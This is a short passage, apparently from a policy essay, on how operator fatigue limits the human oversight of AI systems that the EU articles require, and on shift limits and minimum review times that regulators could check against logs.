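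The EU articles require an operator to understand the system and have the authority to stop it, not just be present. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly argue that meaningful control requires understanding and an effective way to intervene. But an exhausted operator with the right training and a working stop button can still fail to press it in time.

General working-time law may limit the length of a shift, but it treats an hour with two requests the same as an hour with 100. The four-hour limit Uber set after the Tempe crash is the clearest limit on load in that case, but it has the same weakness. A limit on time without a break would probably help most for operators who mainly watch. A minimum time per case would be more useful for operators who review a stream of cases, and a regulator could check it against logs that most companies already keep.
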